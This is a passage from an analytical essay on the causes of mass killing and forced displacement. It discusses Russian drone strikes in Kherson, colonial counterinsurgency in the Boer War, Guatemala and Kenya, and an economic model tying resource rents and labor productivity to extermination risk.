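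The Commission changed its account of the purpose during 2025. In May, it described the main purpose as intimidating the population, according to Brovko and Kovalenko's *Russia committed war crimes when it attacked civilians in the Kherson region*. It had already noticed that the Telegram channels announced further attacks and urged people to leave. At the time, it said the conduct "may amount" to forcible transfer, the crime of forcing people to move from where they lawfully live, according to Ukrinform's *Russian drone strikes on civilians near frontline amount to crimes against humanity*.

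By October the Commission had dropped its earlier "may" and found that the attacks were part of a "coordinated policy to drive out civilians" and amounted to forcible transfer as a crime against humanity. *UN probe finds new Russian crimes against humanity in Ukraine* reports that the area in question had grown from 100 to 300 kilometers along the river, through the Kherson, Dnipropetrovsk and Mykolaiv regions. Saudi Gazette (2025) reported more than 200 deaths. According to Euromaidan Press (2025), the Commission interviewed 226 people and drew on 247 incidents it could locate. Ukrinform's *Russia systematically commits war crimes against civilians in Ukraine* adds that drone pilots had also hit aid distribution points, power facilities and rescuers, and that thousands of people had fled.

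Russia denies that it targets civilians and has accused Ukraine of drone attacks on civilians in areas that Russia occupies. The Commission investigated those accusations but could not reach a conclusion, because it had no access to the territory and Russia did not answer its questions.

The evidence of intent is much stronger than for the school in Minab. The pilots had live video, the attacks went on for more than a year, and people close to the units told residents in writing to get out. It is less certain that annexation was the reason. The finding of forcible transfer depends on an intent to displace people, not on what Russia means to do with the land. Russia claims Kherson, but at the time of the Commission's report it had not declared the annexation of Dnipropetrovsk or most of Mykolaiv. An empty riverbank also has military uses, since the defending army finds fewer shops, drivers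 and repair crews there, and anyone who still moves about is easier to treat as a target. The Commission separately found that Russia had deported and transferred civilians out of areas it already occupied, according to the United Nations announcement *Russian authorities committed crimes against humanity targeting civilian population through drone attacks* (2025). Those removals fit the annexation mechanism more closely.

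Kherson also weakens the rule that an attacker must be advancing, because Russian troops were not crossing the Dnipro. Cheap drones with cameras let them do from the opposite bank some of what soldiers in Lydda and Prijedor did by going from house to house. The troops could stop residents from returning only by continuing to hunt them, so the removal lasts only as long as the attacks do. It also took comparatively few deaths. Two hundred killings can help empty districts where thousands lived, so the death toll is a poor guide to how much eliminationist violence has taken place.

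### Why some annexers keep the population

When Germany took Alsace and part of Lorraine from France in 1871, it acquired about one and a half million people, many of whom wanted to remain French. It gave those who wanted to keep French citizenship time to move out, and tried to turn the rest into Germans. European empires overseas annexed far larger populations and mostly ruled them without removing them. Strachan notes that colonial annexation relied more on assimilation than on ethnic cleansing.

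States that wanted to keep a conquered population often used violence against it anyway. Strachan objects that Downes seems to think women and children were exempt when the British invaded Zululand in 1879, although the British destroyed the country's farming and sacked its capital. MacDonald collected 193 cases of a state fighting a colonial war between 1816 and 2003 and found that the colonial power victimized civilians in 76 percent of them. Downes had found only 29 percent in a smaller set of 84 cases, and MacDonald attributes the gap mainly to a fuller list of wars and to newer histories that uncovered abuses. Burning villages was the most common practice, occurring in 72 percent of cases, while forced resettlement occurred in 31 percent. Much of this violence was meant to make people submit to a ruler who intended to keep them.

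Colonial powers were much more likely to victimize civilians where they had brought in settlers. With war aims, the length of the war and several other features held constant, the predicted probability of victimization was 61 percentage points higher in settler colonies than in colonies that the empire governed directly through its own officials (a log-odds coefficient of 2.94, which multiplies the odds by about 19). Settlers competed with the inhabitants for land. To clear land for grazing, white farmers in Queensland poisoned Aboriginal people's crops and kidnapped women and children. But MacDonald counts a colony as a settler colony once Europeans exceed half a percent of its population, so the group includes places where settlers wanted the inhabitants' labor as well as their land. The result therefore shows that settlers made colonial wars more brutal, but not that they usually wanted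 to remove the inhabitants.

Bulutgil's *The roots of ethnic cleansing in Europe* argues that non-ethnic divisions within the dominant group usually prevent ethnic cleansing. When that group is split, for example between workers and landowners, its radicals have trouble uniting it behind a campaign against a minority. Conflict over territory weakens this restraint. Bulutgil's *Ethnic Cleansing and Its Alternatives in Wartime* tests the idea by comparing the Austro-Hungarian, Ottoman and Russian empires in the First World War, all of which accused minorities of working with the enemy. States where organizations built on class or other non-ethnic divisions had influence were less likely to turn to mass killing. In the Ottoman Empire, the most extreme case, such organizations had little influence, and the government killed most of the empire's Armenians.

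This comparison covers only three empires, and they differed in many other ways, including how much land each had recently lost. But it does expose a gap in Downes's account. The Ottomans were mostly trying to keep their own territory when they destroyed the Armenians, and they feared that Russia would use the Armenians to take some of it. A state can see the people on its land as the basis for a future claim to that land, even if it hasn't conquered anything. The motive is better described as a wish to *hold* contested land. Between states, this motive appears most often in cases of annexation.

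Replacing a population also requires settlers. The political scientist Lachlan McNamee argues in *Settling for Less* (2023) that states colonize frontiers mainly for security, sending loyal settlers to land that a rival or a restive minority might claim. China has done this in Xinjiang and Indonesia in West Papua. McNamee finds that such schemes often fail, and that they become harder as a country grows richer, because potential settlers would rather move to a city. Australia, for example, persuaded few white settlers to move to Papua New Guinea. A government that cannot resettle a territory has less to gain from clearing it, unless it wants an empty buffer zone. Its need for the inhabitants' work and taxes may be another reason to leave them in place.

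Whether a conqueror expects the inhabitants to be loyal probably explains more than any of this. Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 with very few deaths and kept nearly all of its about two million inhabitants, most of whom were ethnic Russians, though it jailed or drove out many Crimean Tatars and others who opposed it. In Kherson, residents marched against the occupying troops in the spring of 2022 and cheered the Ukrainian soldiers who returned that November. Russia wanted both places, but Kherson was the only one where it had reason to expect most people to resist its rule or keep wanting their own country back. A conqueror that expects this has a motive to remove the inhabitants as long as the land is worth holding, whether or not it has any use for their labor.

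## Guerrilla war and attacks on the population that supports the fighters

A government may fear people it has ruled for generations if guerrillas live among them, just as a conqueror may fear the people on land it has just taken. Guerrillas fight in small, hidden groups that avoid pitched battle. Most have few supply lines of their own, so they rely on villagers for food, shelter and information about where the army is. An army that could find them would usually beat them easily.

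Valentino, Huth and Balch-Lindsay argue in *Draining the Sea* (2004) that governments fighting guerrillas often kill civilians on a large scale because this seems easier than finding the guerrillas. The title comes from Mao Zedong's comparison of guerrillas to fish and the people to the water they swim in. Chenoweth, in *Political Violence Thought of the Week*, quotes a book in which Valentino calls the guerrillas' civilian support network "virtually defenseless and impossible to conceal". Even if guerrillas leave a valley overnight, an army can still find the houses, wells and fields there.

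An army can attack this support by burning the crops and houses in a district, which leaves the guerrillas there hungry even if every villager stays loyal to them. It can shoot people in one village to frighten the next village into refusing to help. It can also drive people out of the hills and into guarded towns, where guerrillas cannot reach them. Chenoweth, writing during the Syrian civil war, thought the Assad government's air strikes on rebel-held villages served all these purposes. Such methods also take fewer soldiers than putting a garrison in every village.

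### The evidence from 147 wars

Valentino and colleagues studied all 147 wars from 1945 to 2000. Using a threshold of 50,000 deaths, they found that mass killing was significantly more likely in guerrilla wars than in other wars. Among guerrilla wars, it was much more likely if local people actively supported the guerrillas or if the guerrillas posed a major military threat to the regime. Pischedda (2010), in *Assessing the Effectiveness of Counterguerrilla Mass Killing*, describes guerrilla warfare as the best predictor of government mass killing in that study.

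The comparison among guerrilla wars is the better evidence for the mechanism, because governments killed more civilians where civilians gave the guerrillas more help. Guerrilla wars also tend to be long, rural and frustrating for soldiers. Any of these features could lead to massacres, but they would explain this pattern less well.

*Does Warfare Matter?* (Balcells and Kalyvas, 2014) compares violence against civilians in three kinds of civil war. In irregular wars, lightly armed guerrillas face a regular army. Conventional wars have heavy weapons and front lines. In the third kind, both sides are poorly armed, like the militias of Liberia. The paper measures violence with the Political Instability Task Force's scale for genocide and politicide, for the years 1956 to 2004. With other features held at their averages, the probability of a high level of violence was 12 percent in irregular wars,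 5 percent in conventional wars and 3 percent in wars between poorly armed sides. Such violence was therefore uncommon even in irregular wars, though more than twice as likely as in conventional ones.

Kalyvas (2004), in *The Urban Bias in Research on Civil Wars*, warns that city people write most accounts of wars that peasants fight in the countryside. His own research in Greece found massacres that no history had recorded. Such gaps would make guerrilla wars look less deadly than they were, so they are unlikely to have produced the main result. Civilian support is also hard to measure, and errors there are more worrying because historians may infer support partly from the violence itself, as with plans to annex land. This is especially likely if the army claimed at the time to be punishing the guerrillas' helpers.

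### Information and control

Valentino and colleagues explain why a government attacks the population, but not why it hunts down individuals in one village and shells all of another. Kalyvas offers an explanation in his theory of control and collaboration, which he reviews in *Micro Level Studies of Violence in Civil War* (2012). He assumes that most people in a civil war want above all to survive, so they cooperate with whichever side controls the place where they live. If soldiers are in a village day and night, guerrillas cannot easily punish informers, and villagers become willing to name the people who help the guerrillas. The army can then use selective violence, which targets people for what they individually did. Where guerrillas are in control, the army gets very little information. If it attacks at all, its violence is likely to be indiscriminate, targeting people for where they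 live or what group they belong to.

Kalyvas expects indiscriminate violence usually to backfire. A simple way to see why is to let *h* be the chance that the army kills someone who helps the guerrillas, and *n* the chance that it kills someone who does not. Fear of the army discourages people from helping only if *h* is larger than *n*:

deterrent effect = h − n

If the army shells a whole village, *h* and *n* are about equal, and people gain no safety by staying out of the war. If the guerrillas also protect their helpers, *h* may fall below *n*, making it safer to join them. Pischedda points out that Kalyvas allows for an exception. When guerrillas are too weak to protect anyone, people may submit to the army even if it kills indiscriminately.

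On this theory, better surveillance should lead armies to replace indiscriminate violence with selective violence. It might also reduce total killing, since an army that knows who is helping the guerrillas can arrest, threaten or bribe them. But selective violence can still kill many innocent people. Suppose 200 of a district's 10,000 people help the guerrillas, and a surveillance system flags 90 percent of the helpers and 5 percent of everyone else. It will flag 180 helpers and 490 people who have done nothing. If the army kills everyone on the list, nearly three quarters of the dead will be innocent. Yet because *h* is 0.90 and *n* is only 0.05, helping the guerrillas is far more dangerous than staying out, so the killing still deters people from helping. A government that cared only about deterrence would have little reason to correct the errors.

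Machines do not always give an army better information, either. *The revisionist historiography of Britain's decolonisation conflicts and political science theses* (Scarinzi, 2019) summarizes an argument that mechanized armies are more likely to kill indiscriminately because they have fewer soldiers who can talk to villagers and win their trust. Cameras and phone records might make up for some of this, although they show where a person went more readily than why the person went there.

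The prediction also applies only to a government that wants to stop people from helping its enemy. The Russian pilots over Kherson could see that their targets were civilians and attacked them anyway, because they were trying to drive everyone out.

### Farms and camps in the Second Boer War

In October 1899 Britain went to war with the Transvaal and the Orange Free State, two southern African republics ruled by Boers, who descended mainly from Dutch settlers. British troops had taken both capitals by June 1900. *Boer Guerrilla and British Counter-Guerrilla Operations in South Africa, 1899 to 1902* (Wessels, 2011) dates the Boers' shift to guerrilla war to March of that year. Mounted bands called commandos raided railways and supply columns and then scattered across the open country.

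Almost any Boer farm could give a commando food, shelter and news of British movements. According to *Conflitti Militari e Popolazioni Civili*, a collection on war and civilian populations, British troops first burned farms in January 1900 and did so far more systematically once the guerrilla war was under way. Lord Kitchener, who took command that November, had his troops destroy farms and livestock across the two Boer republics and send the families to what became known as concentration camps. The army also built thousands of small forts, linked them with barbed wire, and swept the areas between them for commandos.

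Britain set up 46 camps. By 1902 the camps held 117,000 Boer women and children and 119,000 Black Africans, whom the British kept in separate camps and put to work, according to World History Encyclopedia. African families had lived on or near the farms, and commandos could take food from them too.

*Conflitti Militari e Popolazioni Civili* reports that about 28,000 white civilians, four fifths of them aged sixteen or under, and at least 23,000 Black civilians died in the concentration camps of the South African War. P. L. A. Goldman led an investigation into the Boer deaths between 1906 and 1914, which Stanley and Dampier (2009) examine in *The Number of the South African War (1899-1902) Concentration Camp Dead*. Nobody counted the Black dead with similar care, so their number was probably higher than 23,000.

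Most of the victims died of disease in crowded and badly supplied camps. *Conflitti Militari e Popolazioni Civili* attributes many of the deaths to poor administration and neglect, and finds no attempt to exterminate the Boers. But the British deliberately destroyed civilians' homes and food and then confined them. This was a policy of civilian victimization even if nobody in command wanted the children to die.

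Downes (2007), in *Draining the Sea by Filling the Graves*, chose this war because it seems to contradict the common belief that indiscriminate violence only strengthens guerrillas. According to Pischedda, Downes thinks the policy worked by denying the commandos supplies and by causing their families so much suffering that some fighters gave up. Downes argues that such a policy is likely to succeed only if the population that supports the guerrillas and the area of fighting are both small, and the guerrillas have neither a refuge across a border nor supplies from abroad.

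The Boers were few, and no foreign government came to their aid. But their two republics covered more than 400,000 square kilometers, an area larger than modern Germany. The British used forts and wire to divide this territory into smaller areas. Scholtz, who compared five wars in southern Africa, including this one, concludes that an army's chances improve as it confines insurgents to a smaller area. An army may therefore be able to reduce the space insurgents have, though at great expense.

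There is good evidence that the policy helped end the war. News of their families in the camps made fighters seriously consider whether to go on, according to *Conflitti Militari e Popolazioni Civili*. In May 1902 Boer delegates voted 54 to 6 to accept the British peace terms, and their recorded reasons included the devastation of the country and the suffering in the camps.

The camps themselves were less clearly useful. Kreienbaum notes in *A Sad Fiasco* that they had not ended the war by late 1901, despite tens of thousands of deaths, and that Alfred Milner, Britain's senior official in southern Africa, came to call them a mistake. In December 1901 Kitchener told his troops to stop bringing families in. Commandos then had to worry about women and children left on land that the British had stripped of food. Burning the farms seems to have exhausted the commandos more than the camps did,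 and the camps may even have helped them by relieving them of the care of their families.

Pischedda tested similar ideas on Sudan's war of 1983 to 2005, in which about two million people died. The government's mass killing of southern civilians coincided with battlefield success when neighboring countries gave the rebels little support. When that support was strong, the rebels advanced quickly despite the killing. This fits Downes's condition about outside supplies. However, rebels who lose their foreign backers usually do worse whether or not the government kills civilians, so the Sudanese case does not show that the killing itself was effective.

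### Guatemala, 1981–83

In 1981 the Guatemalan army began destroying villages on a large scale in the western highlands, where leftist guerrillas were recruiting among the Maya. Soldiers massacred residents and burned their houses and maize. They forced many surviving men into civil patrols to watch their neighbors for the army. By the end of 1983 the guerrillas had lost much of their ground in the highlands.

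Guatemala's truth commission concluded in 1999 that the guerrillas had never been strong enough to pose an imminent threat to the state, and that the government had exaggerated both the threat and the ties between Maya communities and the guerrillas. It also found that the state had committed acts of genocide against Maya groups. As Kalyvas notes, Valentino's book uses Guatemala as one of its main cases of extreme violence in response to a strong insurgency. The commission's findings make this harder to accept. The army was trying to cut guerrillas off from the people who fed them, but it often decided who those people were by their ethnicity, and racism probably made officers more willing to believe that whole communities were hostile.

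The killing also created some of the support it was meant to remove. According to Cederman, Schubiger and colleagues (2020), the guerrillas at first had only marginal support, and indiscriminate violence against the Maya increased it. Using worldwide data on the ethnicity of victims, they find that an ethnic group becomes more likely to take part in a civil war when a state targets its civilians. This is a problem for one of the main results in *Draining the Sea*, the correlation between mass killing and popular support for guerrillas. If mass killing increases that support, the two will be correlated even in wars where the government started killing for other reasons.

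### Are conventional civil wars worse?

*Varieties of civil war and mass killing* (Krcmaric 2018) most directly challenges the link between guerrilla war and mass killing. It finds that mass killing is more likely to begin in conventional civil wars than in guerrilla wars. Krcmaric expects this because a government fighting guerrillas needs the population's cooperation, so it may do better by protecting civilians than by killing them. He also argues that conventional fighting can be especially deadly for civilians in its path.

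Krcmaric used the same classification of civil wars that Balcells and Kalyvas helped to develop, so it is odd that their results point in opposite directions. One possible explanation is how long the wars last. In Balcells and Kalyvas's data, irregular wars lasted 113 months on average and conventional wars only 40. Suppose there are ten wars of each kind, lasting nine years and three years. Mass killing begins in four of the guerrilla wars and continues for five years in each. It begins in three of the conventional wars and is over within a year. These invented figures give three different comparisons:

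| Measure | Guerrilla wars | Conventional wars |
|---|---|---|
| Wars with a mass killing | 4 of 10 (40%) | 3 of 10 (30%) |
| Mass killings begun per year of war | 4 in 90 (4%) | 3 in 30 (10%) |
| Years of war with mass killing | 20 of 90 (22%) | 3 of 30 (10%) |

Guerrilla wars look worse when we count wars, as Valentino and colleagues did, or years of killing, which is closer to what Balcells and Kalyvas measured, but conventional wars look worse when we measure how likely a mass killing is to begin in a given year. Krcmaric's result and the others could therefore all be right.

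The result also depends on which wars guerrilla wars are compared with. Valentino and colleagues compared them with all other wars, including wars between states, where mass killing is rare. MacDonald estimates that about 6 percent of the states that have fought an interstate war since 1816 committed mass killing. Conventional civil wars are a harder test of the theory because they take place among the people both sides want to rule or remove. Bosnia in 1992, for example, had front lines and heavy weapons, and the killing there was mostly about land.

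I expect guerrilla war is one of several routes to mass killing, and Krcmaric's result is a good reason not to call it the main one. His result has little bearing on the narrower claim that governments kill more civilians in those guerrilla wars where the guerrillas have more civilian support and pose a greater military threat.

### What pooled data may hide

MacDonald objects that Valentino and colleagues put colonial wars in the same dataset as civil wars and wars between states without asking whether colonial powers had their own reasons to kill civilians. The dataset also seems to be missing cases. It includes two mass killings in colonial wars after 1945, in Indochina and Algeria, whereas MacDonald, drawing on newer histories, found eight.

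MacDonald's own results support a link between guerrilla war and attacks on civilians. Colonial powers were 18 percentage points more likely to victimize civilians when their opponents used guerrilla tactics. They were 46 points more likely to do so when they saw their opponents as racially different, and 34 points more likely in colonies they ruled through local chiefs and princes than in those they governed directly.

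Guerrilla tactics and race had almost the same estimated effect on the odds of victimization, although the percentage-point increase for race is two and a half times as large. The coefficients are 2.06 for guerrilla tactics and 2.00 for race, so each multiplies the odds by between seven and eight. The percentage points differ because the same change in odds moves a mid-range probability much further than one that is already high. The result for guerrilla tactics is also more consistent, holding in all five of MacDonald's models, while the result for race holds in four.

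Two wars the British East India Company fought in India show how strategy and prejudice can combine. In the 1840s the Sikhs fought the Company mostly in pitched battles. British officers praised their courage, and the Company did not systematically burn villages or crops. In 1855 the Santals of Bengal fought as guerrillas, and the Company destroyed their villages. The governor general wrote that "these people have ceased to deserve mercy". Both opponents were Indian, so a racial divide cannot explain the difference by itself. The Santals' way of fighting gave the Company a military reason to attack villages, and officials also used it as proof that the Santals deserved to be treated this way.

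British conduct in southern Africa points more strongly to race. MacDonald compares the Boer War with the Zulu rebellion of 1906, four years after it ended. When critics exposed conditions in the Boer camps, officials tried to improve them, and the army prosecuted three officers for murdering Boer prisoners and civilians. During the Zulu rebellion, colonial troops drove starving women and children back into the bush, and in two supposed battles they killed every African man they met. The Boers were a much more dangerous enemy, so the military threat cannot explain why they were treated with more restraint.

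Scarinzi used recent historical research to test several explanations of civilian victimization against later British campaigns in Palestine, Malaya, Kenya and Cyprus between 1945 and 1960, and none passed convincingly. Britain tried to avoid harming civilians in Palestine and Cyprus, but in Kenya it moved more than a million people into new villages, where many suffered forced labor, torture and hunger. The Mau Mau rebels had few modern weapons and no foreign backer, so their military strength can hardly explain why Britain was so much harsher in Kenya. Kenya did have a powerful white settler population, and settler soldiers committed many of the atrocities.

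Most colonial wars after 1945 were guerrilla wars, so adding MacDonald's extra cases would probably strengthen the correlation that Valentino and colleagues found. Adding them would also make the correlation harder to interpret, because guerrilla tactics, racial difference and settlers often occurred together in colonial wars.

### When attacking supporters makes military sense

Armies have this motive for killing civilians only when enemy fighters can hide and civilians' help matters to them. An army that faces a front line can attack enemy soldiers directly, so it does not need to destroy villages to get at them, though it may attack civilians for other reasons. Burning villages also does much less damage to a force that gets its food and weapons from abroad than to one like the Boer commandos, who depended on the farms around them.

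The army must also have poor information about who is helping the guerrillas. If Kitchener had known which ten farms in a district were feeding a commando, he would have had little military reason to burn the other hundred.

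## Resource wealth, the value of labor and the choice to kill

An army that burns villages to starve guerrillas attacks civilians because they help the enemy. Civilians also benefit their own government by farming, working in factories and paying taxes, but they may demand a share of the country's oil money. A government that kills them loses their work and taxes but no longer has to meet their demands.

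*Strategic Mass Killings* (Esteban, Morelli and Rohner, 2015) presents a mathematical model of this choice. The model predicts that mass killing is most likely where oil, minerals or land provide a large income that continues with few or no workers (resource rents), and where each person's work adds little to the economy (low labor productivity). It also predicts more killing in polarized countries, where a few large groups face each other, and in countries whose institutions limit how unequally a government can share out the rents.

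### A bargain under the threat of war

Two groups, *i* and *j*, live in one country, and group *j* is in power. The groups have Ni and Nj members, N in total. Each period, each person's work produces β and the country receives resource rents of R, so in peacetime there is βN + R to share. If the groups fight, the war destroys d, and each group's chance of winning equals its share of the population. The groups value income in the next period at δ times the same income today, so a δ close to 1 means they are patient.

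The ruling group has unlimited power in the basic version. It can keep everything for itself, and nothing prevents it from killing the other group. Esteban and colleagues find that it keeps the peace only if:

R < (d − βN)(1 − δ) + δβNj

One way to derive this condition is to compare what the ruling group pays for peace with what it gets in return. It has to pay group *i* enough to stop it from rebelling. If group *i* fought and won, it would take what was left of this period's output, exterminate group *j*, and then live on its own work and all the rents. Income of 1 in every future period is worth δ/(1 − δ) today, so the chance of winning a war is worth this much to group *i*:

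W = (Ni/N) × [βN + R − d + δ(βNi + R)/(1 − δ)]

If the ruling group gives W to group *i*, it gets the group's future work, which is worth δβNi/(1 − δ). It could instead wait until group *i* had disarmed, keep all of this period's output and then exterminate the group, which would save W but lose the future work. Its promise to share is therefore believable only if W is less than δβNi/(1 − δ). Writing out W, dividing both sides by Ni/N and collecting the terms in R gives the condition above.

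If the condition fails, group *i* knows that the ruler will break its promise, so the group does better to rebel and have some chance of surviving. Whoever wins the war then exterminates the loser, because a loser left alive would have the same reason to fight again. This can happen even if the groups do not hate each other, and both would be better off if the ruler could make a binding promise.

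### A worked example

Suppose 100 people are split into two equal groups. A war destroys 20, rents are 30 per period and the discount factor δ is 0.9, so income of 1 in every future period is worth 9 today. The table shows what happens as labor productivity falls.

| Labor productivity (β) | Value of the ruled group's future work | Cost of buying the group off (W) | Highest rents at which peace can hold |
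|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 450 | 415 | 37 |
| 0.8 | 360 | 360 | 30 |
| 0.5 | 225 | 277.5 | 19.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 140 | 2 |

When each person produces 1, the ruled group's work is worth more than it costs to buy the group off. Peace holds because rents are 30, below the threshold of 37 for war. As people produce less, there is less to fight over, so buying the group off costs less, but the value of its work falls faster. Peace breaks down once productivity falls to 0.8. When productivity (β) is 0, the ruled group produces nothing but could still win control of the rents. The threshold is then 2, and the model predicts war followed by extermination.

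Greater resource wealth has a similar effect. If β stays at 1 but rents rise from 30 to 50, buying off the ruled group costs 515, while its work is still worth only 450.

The destructiveness of war, d, matters surprisingly little here. Raising d from 20 to 100 raises the threshold at β = 0 from 2 to only 10, because a patient group weighs one period of destruction against rents that last forever.

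For impatient groups, the effect of productivity can reverse. With two equal groups, the condition becomes:

R < (1 − δ)d + βN(1.5δ − 1)

The last term is negative when δ is below 2/3. More productive workers then make peace harder, because a rebel cares mostly about seizing this year's output and a ruler cares little about people's future work. If δ is 0.5 in the example, the threshold is 10 at β = 0 and falls below zero before β reaches 1. The usual summary of the model, that productive people are safer, therefore applies only to rulers who expect to stay in power long enough to benefit from their work. It may not apply to a government that expects to fall within a year.

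The threshold also depends on the size of the ruling group. At β = 1, it is 64 if the group makes up 80 of the 100 people and 10 if it makes up 20. A large ruling group is safer to live under in this version because rebels who exterminated it would lose the work of 80 people, so they gain less by fighting. If the larger group is in power, peace is hardest to keep when the two groups are nearly equal in size, which fits the prediction about polarized countries.

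### Variations on the model

The results in this part are calculations from the model, not findings by Esteban and colleagues. They test how much the prediction of extermination at β = 0 depends on particular assumptions.

In the example, the ruled group has an even chance of winning a war. If it instead had no chance, perhaps because the government had all the weapons, the ruler would not need to buy it off, so W would be zero. As long as the group's work had any value, the ruler would gain by keeping its members alive and taking what they produced. At β = 0, the ruler would lose that reason to spare them but gain no reason to kill them, and so would be indifferent between the two.

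When a group's work is worth nothing (β = 0), even a small chance of a successful rebellion is enough to make a ruler who cares only about income kill the group. With the other numbers unchanged, buying off a group with a 1 percent chance of winning would cost 2.8. A ruler would spare the group if the combined drawbacks of killing it (the expense, foreign sanctions and the ruler's own revulsion) outweighed that amount. This suggests that very weak groups with no economic value are in less danger than the basic version implies, as long as killing them has some real drawback for the ruler.

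The model also assumes that people use up nothing apart from what the ruler chooses to pay them. But people need land, water, food and energy, which the ruler might want for other uses. If each person uses resources worth more than β, the ruler gains from killing even a harmless group, unless the killing costs more than the gain. In the example with β = 0, suppose each of the 50 people in the ruled group uses resources worth 0.1 per period. Freeing these resources from the next period on is worth 0.1 × 50 × 9 = 45 to the ruler, so the killing would be unprofitable only if it cost more than 45.

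Expelling people would free the same resources as killing them. Esteban, Morelli and Rohner's 2010 draft of *Strategic Mass Killings* covers forced displacement as well as killing because both make the opposing group smaller. Its model does not explain why a government would choose one over the other. When expulsion is easy and the people have somewhere to go, a government that wants only their share of the resources has no economic reason to kill them.

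### When the ruler must share

A law, a peace agreement or a foreign government might seem to protect a minority by forcing the ruler to treat it better. Esteban and colleagues examine such a guarantee. Let λ be the fraction of an equal share per head that the ruler has to give the ruled group. If λ is 1, everyone receives the same amount, and if λ is 0.5, members of the ruled group receive at least half of that. The ruler prefers to keep the group alive only if:

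λ < δβN/(βN + R)

The guarantee costs the ruler λ(Ni/N)(βN + R) in each period, and the ruler will pay no more than δβNi to keep the group's labor. In the worked example, the ruler will pay a guarantee of up to about 69 percent of an equal share when β = 1, and up to 22.5 percent when β = 0.1. When β = 0, the ruler will not pay a guarantee at any positive λ, because the group produces nothing and the ruler could end the payments by killing its members.

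Esteban and colleagues saw this as a danger of outside pressure. In the 2010 draft, they argue that forcing a bad regime to treat a minority better can give it a reason to switch from discrimination to elimination. In a later chapter, *Incentives and Constraints for Mass Killings* (Esteban, Morelli and Rohner 2016), they repeat the warning for minimum standards on the treatment of defeated minorities and extend it to threats of intervention. They argue that one cannot judge either policy without looking at the country's economy and social divisions. The warning applies to a guarantee that controls how much people receive but does not protect their lives. Foreign governments that can enforce such a guarantee may also be able to enforce protection of those people's lives.

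Esteban and colleagues also have a version in which the ruler's power is bounded, where the outcome can differ if R is less than d, meaning that a war would destroy more than a whole period's rents. A further calculation from the model shows why limits on the ruler can matter so much in this case. Suppose that the ruler can exterminate people only after fighting and winning a war. Let β be 0 and rents be 10, with the other numbers unchanged.

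All the future rents are worth 100 today. Either group would value its chances in a war at 40, so the ruling group pays the other group 40 and keeps 60. If it broke the bargain, it would keep 10 this period and then face a war worth 0.9 × 40 = 36 to it today. That totals 46, which is less than 60, so it does better to keep its promise. With unlimited power, it could have taken the 10, exterminated the other group without a fight, and kept the remaining 90.

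In this calculation, the ruler keeps the bargain at β = 0 whenever R is less than d, regardless of how patient it is or how large the two groups are. People whose work is worthless can therefore still be safe in the model if killing them requires a destructive war. Their ability to fight protects them in that case, although it makes them expensive to a ruler who can kill at will.

How hard each group fights also depends on what it expects after the war. In the 2010 draft, larger groups have a stronger incentive to commit mass killing. If only the larger group would commit mass killing after winning, the smaller one fights harder to avoid defeat. In a polarized country, both groups may be willing to do this, and then both fight harder.

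### Darfur as an illustration

The 2010 draft uses Sudan's Darfur region as its main example. Sudan was becoming an important oil producer in the early 2000s. Peace agreements in other parts of the country had raised the prospect of elections, which might have forced the government to share oil revenue more widely. Labor productivity was low, and foreign governments seemed unlikely to intervene quickly. From 2003, government-backed militias killed and expelled civilians from groups they regarded as African. Estimates of the dead ranged from 70,000 to 400,000, and about 1.8 million of the region's 6.5 million people were displaced.

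These facts fit the model, but they also fit other explanations. Rebels had taken up arms in Darfur, and the government attacked the communities it believed supported them. Local militias wanted land and livestock. Most of Sudan's oil lay outside Darfur, but this is less of a problem for the model than it seems, because the ruling group has to share national revenue wherever the wells are. Evidence that Sudanese leaders worried about sharing oil revenue with people from Darfur would support the economic explanation more strongly than the coincidence in timing does.

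### The statistical tests

Esteban and colleagues tested the model on countries from 1960 to 2007, using the Political Instability Task Force's list of genocides and politicides. *Development and the Risk of Mass Atrocities* (Hoeffler 2016), a survey of statistical studies, summarizes the results. Countries that produced more oil and diamonds had a higher risk of mass killing. Income per person was also statistically significant, but the level of democracy had no robust association with the risk. Esteban and colleagues report that their results support the factors in the model.

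The regressions controlled for whether the country was in a civil war and whether mass killing had occurred there the previous year. The second control is important because mass killings often last for years, and without it a single long campaign in an oil-producing country could look like repeated evidence that oil leads to killing.

Other studies are less consistent. According to Hoeffler, Marie Besançon found some evidence that natural resource income raised the risk of genocide from 1960 to 2001. José Montalvo and Marta Reynal-Querol used related data for 1960 to 1999 and found no significant relationship. With so few cases, small changes to the data can produce such differences.

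Esteban and colleagues also compared ethnic groups, using data from Minorities at Risk, a project that follows minorities that face discrimination or have organized politically. Groups were more likely to be victims if their home region produced oil or diamonds. National averages can't show this, because the victims in a country with oil might live far from the oil and have no particular claim to it.

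This result fits the material explanation but goes somewhat beyond the basic model, in which rents belong to the whole country and their location doesn't matter. Governments may attack a group living on oil fields to control the fields, or because they fear the group will secede and take the oil. Both motives are closer to wanting to hold contested land than to wanting to avoid sharing a national budget. Fighting also tends to concentrate around valuable places, which exposes civilians living nearby to more violence of every kind.

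Similarly, Hoeffler reports that groups on better soil were more likely to be victims, and treats soil quality as something that raises rural incomes. In the model, good soil could either raise or lower the risk of killing. It makes the land more valuable to whoever holds it, but it also makes the farmers on it more productive, which gives a ruler more reason to keep them. The higher risk suggests that the land's value outweighed that of its farmers, perhaps because other farmers could replace them, a possibility that the model leaves out.

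### Income is a poor measure of what people's work is worth

The prediction about labor productivity matters most to people whose work may lose its value, but it was tested least well. Esteban and colleagues used income per person as a stand-in for productivity. In their model, income per person is β + R/N, so it also includes resource rents, which are supposed to have the opposite effect to productivity.

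For example, two countries could each have 100 people in equal groups, with d = 20 and δ = 0.9 as before. In the first, each person produces 1 and rents are 30. In the second, each person produces 0.3 and rents are 100. Income per person is 1.3 in both, but the model predicts peace in the first, where rents are below the threshold of 37, and extermination in the second, where they are above the threshold of 12.5. Including oil and diamond production in the regression reduces this problem, but income per person still combines productivity with other rents, such as those from land and other minerals.

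Higher income also goes along with many other things that could prevent mass killing. As Hoeffler points out, richer states can pay and discipline their soldiers, so their armies depend less on looting. Richer states also often have better courts, more educated citizens and more democratic governments. William Easterly, Roberta Gatti and Sergio Kurlat studied mass killings from 1820 to 1998 and found a correlation of 0.55 between income and democracy, which makes it hard to separate their effects. They also found that the risk of mass killing was highest at intermediate incomes, but when they excluded the nineteenth century, the risk fell as income rose.

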